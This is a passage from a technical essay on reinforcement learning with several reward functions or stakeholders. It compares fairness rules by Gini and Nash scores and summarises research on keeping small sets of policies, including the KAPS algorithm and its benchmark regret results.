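| Rule | Gini, 5 parties | Nash, 5 parties | Gini, 10 parties | Nash, 10 parties |
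|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum return | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Highest sum of returns | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Most approvals, α = 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Most approvals, α = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Highest sum of ranks (Borda) | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Highest common rank (max-quantile) | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The first two rules did badly largely because of how the comparison was designed. They used unscaled returns but were scored on relative returns, and the parties' scales differed by a factor of up to 20 with five parties and up to 40 with ten. The comparison omits a fairer rival, which is to maximise the minimum *relative* return. A single linear programme can do this.

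The comparison among the four rank-based rules is more informative. Approval voting led to more inequality than the highest common rank, as expected, because it guarantees nothing to parties who don't approve. Overall welfare was similar, and the differences with ten parties are within sampling error. At α = 1, approval voting served one randomly selected party perfectly and ignored almost all the others. A strict standard can thus make the computation harder and also satisfy fewer parties.

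### Keeping several policies

The third repair is to prepare several policies, keeping the thresholds and the list unchanged. The agent can then choose among them if it learns which reward function applies before it starts. Having one policy per reward function removes the conflict, but each extra policy may need testing, approval or training for the people who carry it out. The aim is therefore a small set that includes at least one acceptable policy for every reward function.

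Several papers address versions of this problem by looking for a set of solutions instead of a single one. *Few for Many* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looks for about five solutions that together serve more than a hundred objectives. It judges each objective by the best solution in the set and minimises the largest remaining shortfall. This requires far fewer solutions than covering the whole Pareto front, which would take 100,000 for six objectives at ten points per dimension. *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks* (Ge, Lanier and colleagues, 2025) trains a committee of policies that, with high probability, includes a near-optimal one for a new task. The guarantee holds when a few numbers describe each task, and the paper reports that without such a limit even approximate solutions are intractable. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*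 (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) addresses uncertainty about how to combine stakeholders' returns, using a portfolio of policies that covers a family of welfare measures ranging from the sum of the returns to the lowest one.

KAPS, an algorithm by Lutz and colleagues, is the first to find the best set of k policies exactly for a finite list of environments, which may differ in rewards, transition probabilities or both. It minimises the worst regret over the list, assuming that the agent learns the true environment before it acts and then picks the most suitable policy from the set. All the policies are deterministic and memoryless. Memory is excluded because an agent could use it to work out from experience which environment it was in and then change its behaviour, so a single policy could act as several.

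The algorithm consists of two searches, one inside the other:

1. The outer search divides the environments into k groups, one environment at a time, starting with those that conflict most with another. It abandons a division as soon as a lower bound on its regret reaches the best result so far.
2. For each complete division, the inner search finds the best policy for each group. It picks a state and an action, and splits the remaining policies into those that take this action there and those that don't.
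3. To get a lower bound for such a set of policies, the inner search solves each environment separately under the same restrictions. No shared policy can do better than these separate solutions, so if their regret is already too high, the whole set can go.

Lutz and colleagues tested KAPS on six kinds of problem. The table shows the smallest version of each. Regret is the discounted total with γ = 0.999, so dividing by 1,000 gives the regret per step.

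| Benchmark | Environments | What differs between them | Regret of the best single policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 18 | costs of repair and replacement | 555 |
| Taxi | 6 | weather, passengers, costs, rewards | 12.5 |
| Power management | 6 | rate of requests, price of energy | 5.92 |
| Frozen Lake | 7 | position of holes in the ice | 1.00 |
| Cliff Walking | 5 | wind | 0.66 |
| Disaster Rescue | 12 | obstacles, position of a swamp | 0.34 |

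In all six, adding the second policy reduced regret the most. In Frozen Lake, the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so a regret of 1.00 means that the best single policy almost never gets there in some layout where another policy almost always would. Two policies bring the regret to zero for all seven layouts. Two also eliminate regret in power management and reduce it substantially in the other four, where further policies bring smaller gains.

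Five of the six benchmarks change the transition probabilities, and some of those also change the rewards. Only Maintenance changes the rewards alone, so it is the most relevant to reward sets. In it, a machine has six levels of wear, and the agent can wait, service it, repair it or replace it. Running a healthy machine costs 0.1 per step and running a failed one costs 8, so a regret of about 0.56 per step is considerable. On larger versions, KAPS with two policies found provably optimal solutions within about 100 seconds for up to 100 combinations of costs, and for machines with up to 501 levels of wear.

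The drop in regret from one policy to two may overstate the benefit of a second policy, because the single policy can't randomise. Suppose two reward functions each give 1 for a different action. The best deterministic policy has a regret of 1, a coin toss has 0.5 and a pair of policies has 0, so randomising achieves half the improvement without a second policy. Lutz and colleagues consider the restriction to deterministic policies mild, since small sets of them already had little or no regret, but that doesn't show how much a single randomised policy could have reduced regret. Solving a linear programme with 25 unknowns would answer this for Maintenance.

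Their proof that the problem is NP-hard, even with one policy, also depends on changing transitions. It turns each clause of a 3-SAT formula into an environment where answers that satisfy the clause lead to a rewarded state, so it doesn't cover lists in which only the rewards differ. Such lists are also hard for deterministic policies, as the earlier example with 100 yes-or-no decisions shows. With randomised policies, finding a single policy is easy, but dividing the reward functions into groups that can each share a policy can still be hard. In the network construction from the proof about approvals, k policies can give every party its best return exactly when k colours are enough to colour the nodes so that no two linked nodes match. Deciding whether k colours are enough is a standard NP-complete problem when k is three or more.

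### When more policies don't help

Using several policies helps when the parties use separate copies of a system, as with a language model that answers each user individually, or when only one party is affected at a time. It doesn't help at the pump. One policy would be acceptable to the farmers and another to the neighbours, the crew and the power company, but there is only one pump, and whichever policy it follows affects all four parties. Alternating between the two policies from week to week doesn't help either, because an alternating schedule is a policy with memory, and the certificate rules out every such policy.

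Keeping several policies doesn't help when the reward functions are rival guesses at a designer's aim and the agent never learns which is right. Choosing among the policies at random gives the same expected returns as a single randomised policy, so an infeasible list of reward functions stays infeasible. If the agent learns only which of two groups contains the true reward function, one policy per group is enough, provided each group is feasible by itself.

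Late information can still be useful if the early steps do no lasting damage. With γ = 0.99, the first ten steps make up about 10% of the discounted time. An agent that learns the true reward function after ten steps, and can still go anywhere it could have gone at the start, loses at most about a tenth of the range of rewards. In the environment where the first choice leads permanently to one of two states, information that arrives even one step late doesn't help.
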